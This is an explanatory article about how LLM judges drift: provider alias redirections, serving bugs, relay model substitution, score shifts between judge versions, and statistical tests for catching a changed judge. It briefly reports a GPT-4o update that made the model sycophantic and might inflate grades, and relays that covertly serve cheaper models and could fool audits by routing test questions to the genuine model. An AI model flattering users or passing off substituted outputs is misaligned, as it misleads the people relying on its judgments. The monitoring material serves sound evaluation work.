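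An alias can also change twice quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to roll the update back. The API name chatgpt-4o-latest followed the model in ChatGPT, so a judge called by that name may have changed and changed back within days. OpenAI recommended other models for most API work and offered this one for trying out improvements. We don't know how far the update would have moved a judge's scores, but a model that flatters people in conversation might well grade more generously too.

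### When Google redirected a dated name

Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 in April 2025. On May 6 it released a successor dated 05-06 and announced in the changelog that the old name would automatically point to it. Developers protested in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One posted part of an API reply with the May model's name in the version field, although the request had specified the March model. Together with Google's changelog entry, this confirms the redirection.

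The thread's author argued that, throughout the industry, a date in a model's name means a fixed snapshot. Others replied that Google had never promised stability for a preview. The terms did allow the change, but a benchmark maintainer who published a result under the March name in mid-May would have unknowingly attributed it to the wrong model.

The posted reply also shows how a redirection could leave a reasoning judge without enough tokens to give its score. It used 17,112 tokens, of which 8,920 were the prompt and 8,192 were the output. The developer said 8,192 was the output limit and blamed the new model's longer reasoning for using it up.

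Google Cloud apparently kept serving the March model. A user in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* compared replies there, including their token counts and probabilities, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The March and May names gave completely different replies, while the March preview and an experimental March release gave identical ones. The identical replies are stronger evidence than the different ones, because a single model can vary even at temperature 0, but two different models would be very unlikely to produce the same text with the same probabilities. For a time, the same name seems to have referred to two models, depending on which Google service received the request.

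Google has since done this again. In February 2026 it announced that gemini-3-pro-preview would shut down on March 9. On that day the name began to point to gemini-3.1-pro-preview instead, so a team expecting an error message would have received scores from a new judge. The changelog gave 11 days' notice, less than the two weeks in Google's current terms, although Google may have emailed customers earlier.

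On October 8, 2026, Google extended the redirections to stable model names. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash go to gemini-3.6-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks. In July, Google's documentation still used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example of a stable model. A team that pinned either model, as Google advises, would now have a different judge unless it had switched providers or stopped grading. This is a moved name rather than a silent change because Google published it, but a team that doesn't read the changelog would notice only that its scores had changed.

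### Faults behind an unchanged name

Even if every request reaches the right weights, the serving software can degrade the results. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had worsened some of Claude's replies since August. One was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests for that model at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. This would defeat repeated grading by a judge model, because all 16 calls about one answer could go to the same faulty server.

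Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, which a team would probably notice. The third was harder to spot because it occurred only with certain batch sizes. The software that selects the most likely tokens could drop the top one, so a judge at temperature 0 could return its second most likely score. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic could inspect its servers, so its account is the strongest evidence outsiders can get that the faults occurred, but it doesn't measure their effect on grading.

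OpenAI reported comparable faults in 2026, this time in how its models read images. In March it fixed what it called a small bug in GPT-5.4 and told users they did not need to do anything. On September 25 it fixed a more serious bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and recommended that users with image inputs rerun their evaluations. A judge that grades text would have been unaffected, but a team that used GPT-6 Sol to grade screenshots of its web pages on September 23 and again on September 26 could have seen the scores rise even though the pages had not changed.

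User reports are much weaker evidence than a provider's account. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a developer describes using the model to categorize short audio clips in batches of 33 and score each clip from 0 to 100. The results had recently become less consistent, although the settings, including temperature 0, had not changed since April. Google's changelog lists no change to the model in July, but a silent change is still possible. The report doesn't establish one, because the developer compared "the same kind of audio" rather than the same clips, and the new clips may have been harder to classify.

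### What a reseller adds

Many users call a model through a relay, a gateway run by a reseller, instead of calling the provider directly. Some relays change requests openly, as OpenRouter does with the temperature setting. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a relay can also cheat by charging for an expensive model while serving a smaller one, or a version with lower numerical precision, for some or all requests. Because the relay passes the reply back, a correct model name in the reply doesn't prove that the right model wrote it.

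Miao and colleagues test a relay by asking it the same simple questions many times, such as to pick a number, letter or color from a list. Models favor some options even when they are supposed to choose at random, so one might pick 7 in 60% of replies and another in 25%. The test compares how often each option comes back from the relay and from the provider's official API. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests to the relay. It cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced in the study. In trials that substituted each of 16 models for every other, the method detected most of the substitutions.

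A failed audit shows that the relay behaves differently from the official API, but not why. A hidden system prompt or a changed setting can produce the same result as a substituted model. A dishonest operator might also pass the audit by detecting its questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Still, a team that wants to know whether its judge has changed should rule out the relay first, and the audit is an inexpensive way to check it for problems.

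### A silent update that may not have happened

In June 2026, Liu reported a silent change in a dated OpenAI snapshot in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. This would be an important exception to OpenAI's promise. Liu used the snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as a judge and got opposite results in May and June. Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but the data fit a fault at the reseller better.

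The experiment measured how a judge's preferences shape an AI agent that learns from them. The agent had 11 strategies, which were short instructions such as "solve the task step by step" or "use analogies". In each round, it picked a strategy at random, with higher-weighted strategies more likely to be picked, and answered a task. The judge compared the answer with one written under a fixed strategy. A win increased the chosen strategy's weight, and a loss reduced it.

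Liu trained the agent on text tasks, on tasks about visual subjects, and on one kind after the other. The coupling coefficient measures how much the earlier training affected the final weights:

$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

Here $w_B$ is the list of weights after training on task type $B$ alone, and $w_{A \to B}$ is the list after training on $A$ and then $B$. The coefficient is zero if the two lists are identical. In May, the coefficients for eight runs that went from text to visual tasks averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, the coefficients were exactly zero for all eight runs in each direction.

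All these calls went through a reseller called api2d. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment through another reseller, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, with coefficients of 0.99 and 1.17 in the two directions. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot for everyone, the DMXAPI runs should have shown the change too. OpenAI could have made a change and reversed it within weeks, but a problem with api2d explains the same results without a second unannounced update. Liu calls the DMXAPI run a completed "official API replication", but writes in the paper's limitations section that no such replication was attempted.

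The exact zeros are even harder to explain by a new version of GPT-4o. A judge with different preferences would still have changed the weights. Even a judge that chose winners at random would have changed them, and Liu's test with a random judge ended with clearly uneven weights. With strategies drawn at random in every round, two training sequences would almost never end with identical weights unless the weights never changed, for example because the judge's replies were empty or unreadable and the program skipped the update.

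Other parts of the study show the same all-or-nothing pattern. The last column below is the average that the runs without a zero must have had to produce Liu's overall means for text-to-visual training:

| Judge | Runs | Runs at exactly zero | Mean of all runs | Mean of the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 8 | 0.00 | none |
| Qwen, first batch through Alibaba's DashScope | 10 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
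| Qwen, larger batch through DashScope | 30 | 25 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek, judging its own answers | 30 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The low averages come from mixing zeros with a few runs of roughly normal size, which looks like a process that either works or fails. If the judges had gradually lost their preferences, many runs should have fallen between zero and one. In another part of the study, Liu excluded a GPT-4o run as a data artifact because it ended with perfectly equal weights and an accuracy of zero, and the June runs deserved the same suspicion.

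api2d could also have started serving a cheaper model that ignored the required reply format, in which case the program might have received no usable verdicts. A change by OpenAI to GPT-4o's reply format could have had the same effect, but that change would have to be absent from the DMXAPI runs. A substitute model that gave normal verdicts would probably have produced a different nonzero coefficient. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be an ordinary fault at api2d, such as failed calls or an altered reply format, followed by a substituted model and then an update by OpenAI.

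Liu reports a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce such a large difference between May and June. This is good evidence that something changed, but not of what changed. All eight June runs used the same reseller and program, so a single fault could have affected all of them.

The stored June weights could answer part of the question. If all 11 are still equal, at about 0.091 each, no verdict ever changed them. The judge's raw replies would be more useful because they would show whether api2d returned verdicts, error messages or nothing.

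A direct comparison would have identified the source while the problem lasted. Liu could have saved one set of answer pairs and sent it on the same day through api2d, DMXAPI and OpenAI's own API:

| api2d | DMXAPI | OpenAI's own API | Most likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable verdicts | Normal | Normal | api2d |
| No usable verdicts | No usable verdicts | No usable verdicts | OpenAI, or the program reading the replies |
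| Unusual verdicts | Normal | Normal | A substituted model or altered request at api2d |
| Unusual verdicts | Unusual verdicts | Unusual verdicts | A change at OpenAI |

The study cost about $44 for roughly 26,000 calls, so a few hundred more calls would have added very little. The effect was back through DMXAPI by June 27, but a new test through api2d could still have shown whether the fault there persisted.

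## How far do scores move when one judge version replaces another?

Replacing one judge version with another has moved average essay scores by as much as 13% of the scale and cut the share of research papers a judge would accept by more than 50 percentage points. Some new versions were stricter than the old ones, and others were more lenient. These shifts are easier to measure than silent changes because anyone can compare the two versions' scores on the same work while both are available.

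### Five changes of judge on the same essays

Sunkavalli's essay audit included five pairs of judges in which one could plausibly replace the other. Four are successive versions of one product, and the fifth goes from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, two generations of Meta's models. Both judges in each pair scored the same 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. A positive shift means that the newer judge was more lenient:

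| Change of judge | Shift in points | Distance from human scores | Weighted kappa | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
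| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

(Some shifts differ by a point from the distances shown because of rounding.)

If two versions were equally severe, swapping the "old" and "new" labels on an essay's scores would make no difference. Sunkavalli swapped them at random many times, and in 99% of these trials the biggest shift was smaller than all five real shifts. On the online shop's 100-point scale, the largest real shift would be about 13 points, compared with the 8-point fall (from 0.86 to 0.78) that worried the team.

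Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that severity would change while agreement with people stayed the same, so a team that checked only agreement would miss the change. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and treated a change of less than 0.02 as no change. The prediction failed because none of the five pairs met that standard. Agreement clearly changed in four pairs, and the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive.

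This is only limited reassurance, because weighted kappa depends partly on how severely the judge scores. In the table, kappa rises when the new judge's scores are closer to the human average and falls when they are further away. Llama went from 30 points above the human scores to 40 below, so it was about as far off as before and its kappa hardly changed. A uniform shift doesn't affect correlation, which never changed by more than 0.03. A team that tracked only correlation would have seen Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5 and missed the 133-point shift in scores.

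All the calls went through one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, and some of the model names were aliases, so each score shift could reflect a change in the weights, the serving stack, or both. The judges graded only essays and did not reason before scoring.

The shift between versions can depend on the essays. On the four sets of English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was on average more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 by about 3% of the score range, but in Portuguese it was 13% harsher. The English result is shaky because rewording the rubric changed the judges' order so much on those essays. Nova 2 Lite was at least 10% more lenient than its predecessor in both languages.

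### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang avoided the problem of the serving stack by using open-weight judges and fixing the exact files for each version. They also looked beyond the average score. In their model, judge version $v$ gives item $x$ the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v)$$

where $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ holds the weight of each quality, $b_v$ is an offset and $g_v$ converts the total into a score. A new offset moves the origin of the scale. New weights can change the order of the items. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution, which means that different items get almost the same score.

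Suppose an old judge scores four research proposals from 1 to 10, with a pass mark of 6. Each of the last three columns shows a possible successor:

| Proposal | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Passes | C and D | D | A and D | All four |

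If the new version scores every proposal 2 points lower, adding 2 points to each score recovers the old ones. The new version might instead rank A above C because it gives more weight to novelty, if A is an original idea with a weak method and C is a careful study of a familiar question. No adjustment that preserves the order of the new scores can put A back below C. If the new scores no longer distinguish the proposals, no adjustment can recover the old ones. Of these three changes, only the uniform shift changes the average score.

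### Three open-weight pairs

Zhang and Yang's judges scored 348 proposals derived from machine learning conference papers. A test set of 48 included 12 proposals chosen as sound and 12 as flawed, and the other 300 formed a pool chosen without regard to defects. The pool results below cover 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. SD stands for the standard deviation of the scores:

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
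|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the test set | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals | 1.88 to 3.17 SD | 1.00 to 3.92 SD | 0.73 to 0.24 SD |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Main change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

The new Qwen version was more lenient than the old one by about the same amount on both sets, and it was better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

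Gemma's average shift across the pool is compatible with no shift, so its direction is uncertain. The average is small because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. When Zhang and Yang divided the pool into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores, Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. This looks like an improvement, and Gemma 4's scores did follow the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five open-weight judges' scores did.

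Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It was apparently still responding to their content, because its explanations were specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. The problem appeared when it had to give a number. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the rubric restored part of the spread in scores. The same rewording hardly affected the old version's scores.

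The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is close to the roughly 70% that random selection would produce. But this figure is uncertain because 93% of scores are equal, so the rule for breaking ties decides most of the list. A second comparison in the same study gives a turnover of only about 34%. Even without a change of version, rerunning the old one changed 38% of its top 30%. In the second comparison, changing the version replaced more of the top 30% than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

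Zhang and Yang then gave the same six judges 48 short programs to review, half of them with a bug. Mistral 3.2 did not collapse on this task, but it was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor. Qwen, which had shifted consistently on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. A team that uses one judge for several tasks therefore has to check the new version on each task.

### Accuracy in pairwise comparisons

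A team might accept a shift in severity if the new judge were reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares judges on four human-labeled datasets, three of them pairwise. It tests four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, from M2 to M2.7.

Among neighboring models, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the 4-billion-parameter one brought a clear improvement. Accuracy on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of answer pairs, rose from 46.3%, no better than chance, to 61.7%. Accuracy on human preferences from Chatbot Arena also improved. None of the other 16 comparisons between neighboring models was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases.

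Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts, because the new version can correct ten mistakes and make ten others. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, looked for these new mistakes. They had judges grade how well a passage answers a search query, using the same prompts for each version. When asked for a grade directly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it made mistakes on 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

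The prompt could also determine whether an upgrade helped. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt. With a prompt that first checked which of several questions the passage answered, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A prompt tuned for one version can therefore work poorly with the next.

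### Are newer judges stricter?

Newer judges are not always harsher, though Zhang and Yang describe this as a common assumption in planning. Their Qwen result disproves it as a general rule. In Sunkavalli's five pairs, the newer judge was stricter three times and more lenient twice. Yang and colleagues' results can't show whether newer judges are harsher, because in a pairwise comparison a harsh judge and a mild one can pick the same winner.

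In other comparisons too, the replacement judge was sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on Zhang and Yang's test set and by 0.73 SD on the larger pool. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash, though V4 Pro is a more capable model in the same series rather than a later version. In *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), which tests customer service agents, GPT-5 gave pass rates up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 did for the same conversations. GPT-5 usually counted a handover to a human as a success on the grounds that the agent had tried everything, which was right in some cases and too generous in others.

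The strongest evidence that newer judges are stricter comes from Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. In November 2026, Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before it had announced any decisions. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept. On a sample of 24 papers, the share of votes to accept fell steeply over five versions of Claude Opus released within about seven months:

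| Reviewer | Share of votes to accept |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Rerunning Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 changed the accept-or-reject decision on only one paper for each model, so run-to-run variance can't explain the fall in acceptance rate. Guo repeated the comparison on 183 randomly chosen submissions, of which Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Of these papers, 95 went from accept to reject and none went the other way. On 60 submissions, the acceptance rate fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

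Telling the judges that about 30% of submissions are accepted, and asking for ratings to match, did not help. Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose even higher, to 92%, and Opus 5.5's stayed at 12%.

Guo compared eleven steps from one generation to the next across the Claude, Gemini and GPT lines. Six lowered the share by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less in either direction. The eleven comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same few papers and three of them start from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Still, no step made a judge much more lenient. A team that reviews research papers with Claude Opus or Gemini can reasonably guess that the next version will be stricter. For other tasks and models, the evidence is enough to expect a shift but not to predict its direction.

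### Why the same facts did not produce the same scores

A new judge version may score differently because it has more knowledge of the subject. Qwen 3.6, for example, could identify 29% of the proposals from memory, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If knowledge were the only reason the scores differed, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together.

Zhang and Yang used the Qwen and Gemma pairs to test whether giving both versions the same facts about a proposal narrows the gap between their scores. They attached about six short facts to each proposal, such as the planned datasets. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, which could be chance, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.14 SD or more. A placebo list of general statements about the research area reduced the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD. Any small effect of the lists therefore seems to come from the extra text rather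 than the facts.

The test is limited, though, because the facts covered only about 5% of the problems human reviewers had found in the proposals, by a rough count of shared words. Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of defects, which covered 29%. These lists narrowed Qwen's gap by 0.33 SD but Gemma's by only 0.05, and a follow-up with Mistral found no benefit. Complete notes written by experts might do better, but nobody has tried them in this setting.

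Two versions with the same information can still identify different faults or weigh the same faults differently. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' explanations for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. The assessments were essentially the same in fewer than 20% of these cases for Gemma and Mistral, and in 46% for Qwen. Qwen 3.6 listed more faults per proposal than Qwen 3.5 but gave higher scores.

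Claude Opus's written reviews became much more negative between versions 4.6 and 5.5. Guo took reviews that the two versions had written of 79 papers, removed all scores and recommendations, and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate each review without seeing the paper. In two rounds of rating, GPT-6.1 Sol would have accepted 35% and 38% of the papers based on Opus 4.6's reviews, but only 1% based on Opus 5.5's. Most of this difference remained after Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language. The rewritten reviews listed a median of 12 weaknesses for Opus 4.6 and 27 for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the papers supported 87% of Opus 4.6's criticisms and 83% of Opus 5.5's, so the newer version was mostly finding more real faults.

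Opus 4.6 was also lenient when it converted its criticisms into a rating. It voted to accept 65% of the papers in its original reviews, but only 28% when it was given those reviews again without the scores or the papers. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate fell from 14% to 7% in the same comparison. The version change therefore affected both what the judge wrote about a paper and how it converted that into a verdict.

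### A pass mark, a trend line and a ranking

How much a version change moves the pass rate depends on how many scores lie near the pass mark. Suppose essay scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180 points and the pass mark is 600. If the average is 650, switching to a judge version that scores essays 133 points lower cuts the pass rate from 61% to 32%. If the average is 900, the same switch cuts it from 95% to 82%.

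Decisions at real pass marks have shifted just as much. With a pass mark of 6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 33% of the proposals in Zhang and Yang's pool, compared with 12.5% in the smaller test set. A rule that flags every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers in Guo's sample under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5. In Sunkavalli's audit, 56% of all the Portuguese essays met a pass mark of 600 with human grading but failed when Nova Lite graded them. Nova 2 Lite scored the essays 125 points higher on average, so many more students would presumably pass if a school upgraded, even if their writing didn't change.

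Replacing the judge can make students appear to improve or decline when their work hasn't changed. Sunkavalli calculated that if the same essays were rescored after Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, the cohort would appear to decline by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. A school that had adopted each Sonnet version in turn would have seen its average rise by 45 points and then fall by 133. If the school moved a fifth of its grading to the new version each week, the false decline would look gradual, at about 27 points a week for five weeks.

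If a new judge version shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same unless some scores come from the old version. In that case, items graded by Sonnet 4.5 have an average advantage of 133 points over items graded by Sonnet 4.6.

Papers can change order even when the new version regrades all of them. Guo asked each judge to estimate where a paper ranked among all submissions. On 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, while two runs of the same version reached 0.87 or 0.94 on a smaller sample. The two versions' lists of the top 17 papers had about 12 in common, a much closer match than the acceptance rates would suggest.

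Replacing a judge with a different model can change a ranking of AI systems a great deal, even though such rankings may be steadier than rankings of single papers because they average over many items. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three providers rank nine systems on the same 4,000 comparisons. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and a ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The judges were not successive versions of one model, so this range doesn't show how much an ordinary upgrade would change a ranking.

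Sunkavalli also tested whether severity affects the ranking of the judges, which matters to a team choosing one by its agreement with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the twelve judges by weighted kappa before and after the correction. Of the 66 pairs of judges, 16 swapped places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The audit therefore gives no evidence that severity changes which judge ranks highest, although it could not have detected a reversal smaller than about 0.11.

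## How can a changed judge be told apart from a changed system?

The most direct way is to have the judge periodically regrade a fixed set of stored outputs, called an anchor set. The stored outputs don't change, so if their average score moves by more than run-to-run noise can explain, the grading has changed.

Suppose the online shop stored 100 chatbot answers that averaged 0.86 when its weekly mean was also near 0.86. After the weekly mean falls to 0.78, the team has the judge grade the stored answers again. If they still average 0.86, the judge probably didn't cause the drop, and the team should look at the chatbot, the customers' questions and the size of the weekly sample. If they now average 0.79, the change in grading accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.08 drop.

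The anchors need to go through the same program, prompt and settings as the live answers. They will then also reveal an edited prompt or empty replies that the program counts as 0. But the average alone can't distinguish these causes from a change at the provider, so the team has to check its own records before blaming the provider.

### A paired test on old answers

The simplest test compares each anchor's new score with its own old score. If $\bar d$ is the average difference over $m$ anchors and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

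$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Pairing the scores helps because it removes the large differences between good and bad answers. It also needs no human scores, although without them the team can't tell whether the old judge or the new one is closer to the truth.

Run noise of 4 points in each score gives the differences a standard deviation of 5.7 points even if nothing has changed. Suppose a new judge version also reacts differently to individual answers, raising the standard deviation $s_d$ to 8 points. With 20 anchors, the standard error is 1.8 points, so an 8-point drop gives a $t$ of about 4.5 and is easy to detect, but a 2-point drop gives a $t$ of only 1.1. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ points, the team needs about $(2.8\,s_d/\delta)^2$ anchors, or 125 for a 2-point shift.

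Sunkavalli tried this on the Portuguese essays, using the five version changes described in the previous section. With 20 essays, the paired test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays. When the judge had not changed, the test gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, as expected at the 5% significance level. Each essay's score was the mean of three calls, so 20 essays meant 60 calls per version. A team that grades each anchor once will need more anchors.

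Monitoring the judge's agreement with people works less well. At the same false-alarm rate, weighted kappa detected the 133-point shift between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. Kappa also doesn't show the direction or size of the shift, which a team needs to correct its scores.

The timing of the checks matters too. During the audit, Sunkavalli had every judge score 12 extra anchor essays at temperature 0 at the start, at the day boundary and at the end. When Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the project, the checks showed it within hours because all 12 requests failed. But the only successful check of that judge came 2.8 minutes before its last Portuguese score, so it gives no evidence of how the judge behaved at the start. A team should have the judge score the anchor essays before recording any scores it plans to use.

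A paired test on the average also misses changes that cancel out. If a new version takes 10 points off half the anchors and adds 10 to the other half, $\bar d$ is zero. To catch such changes, the team can grade every anchor twice with the original judge when it creates the set, and store both sets of scores. If two runs of the original judge typically differ by 4 points per answer and today's scores differ from the old ones by 9, the judge has changed even though its average hasn't.

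### Why constant checking causes false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A team that runs an independent test every week has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within ten weeks and a 93% chance within a year. Many monitoring programs test after every new score, using a rolling window of recent data. Because these tests share most of their data, each one adds less risk than an independent test would, but the total risk keeps growing.

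Li measured how often a rolling z-test raises false alarms. The test compares the recent average with a baseline after every new anchor score. On simulated streams of grades in which the judge never changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with one dataset and 67% with another. When Li introduced a change, the test had already raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs with the first dataset.

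For weekly checks, a team can fix the number of tests in advance and divide the error rate among them. With 52 tests a year at a level of about 0.1% each, the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%. This works well for a team that regrades its anchors on a schedule, but less well for continuous monitoring, where the number of tests is very large or unlimited.

### A bet against the judge

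In June 2026 Li proposed a test that a team can check after every score without inflating the false-alarm rate. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The anchors need human scores, and both these and the judge's scores run from 0 to 1. Each time the current judge grades an anchor, the program calculates a rescaled gap:

$$g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2}$$

where $y_i$ is the judge's score and $h_i$ is the human score. The gap is 0.5 when they agree and lower when the judge is harsher. The baseline $g_0$ is the average gap of the original judge over the whole anchor set. A judge that has always been harsh therefore causes no alarm, because only a departure from its usual harshness counts.

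The program starts with a wealth of 1 and bets part of it on every anchor. The bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the stake. A second bet with the opposite sign pays off if the judge becomes more lenient.

The shop's judge normally scores 6 points below the human panel, so its baseline gap is (−0.06 + 1)/2, or 0.47. Suppose a new version scores about 10 points lower still, and the stake stays at 1.5:

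| Human score | Judge's score | Gap | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1 + 1.5 × 0.09 = 1.135 | 1.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 1.075 | 1.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1 − 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.985 | 1.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 + 1.5 × 0.07 = 1.105 | 1.33 |

The judge scored the third answer higher than usual, so the bet lost a little on that answer. The bet on a more lenient judge would have shrunk from 1 to 0.73 over the same four anchors.

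If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps scatter around the baseline and each bet is fair, meaning that the number multiplying the wealth averages exactly 1. In a fair game that starts with 1 and never allows debt, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. This result, Ville's inequality, lets the team check the wealth after every anchor.

The alarm threshold depends on the number of bets. Li's first dataset has five rubrics, each with one bet that the judge has become harsher and one that it has become more lenient, which makes ten bets. With a threshold of 100 for each bet, the chance that any of them ever gives a false alarm is at most 10%. The shop has one rubric and two bets, so a threshold of 20 keeps that chance to the same 10% limit. At the average growth rate in the table, the wealth would pass 20 after about 43 anchors and 100 after about 65.

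Li's program also adjusts the stake. It divides the average of the past values of $g_0 - g_i$ by the average of their squares, so the stake is larger when the gaps have moved consistently in one direction. The program must set each stake before the next score arrives, or the game would not be fair. For the four anchors above, the formula gives 12.8, but the program caps the stake at 1.89 because a larger one could make the wealth negative. The shop's next stake would therefore rise from the 1.5 in the table to 1.89.

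### Deciding whether to blame the judge

The anchors don't measure the product, so Li runs a separate monitor on the live answers. An inexpensive judge scores every live answer, the main judge scores about 30% of them, and an alarm goes off if quality falls clearly below normal for any combination of topic and rubric.

A harsher judge can set off this alarm too, and it may do so before the anchors have produced enough evidence. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of live answers, 300 in the main configuration, before it blames the product:

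| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | No change |
| Only the anchor alarm goes off | Judge |
| Both go off, the anchor alarm first or at most 300 answers after the live one | Judge |
| The live alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within 300 answers | Product |

In one simulated run, Li made the judge stricter at answer 300. The anchor alarm went off at answer 735 and the live alarm at answer 1,098, so the change was correctly attributed to the judge.

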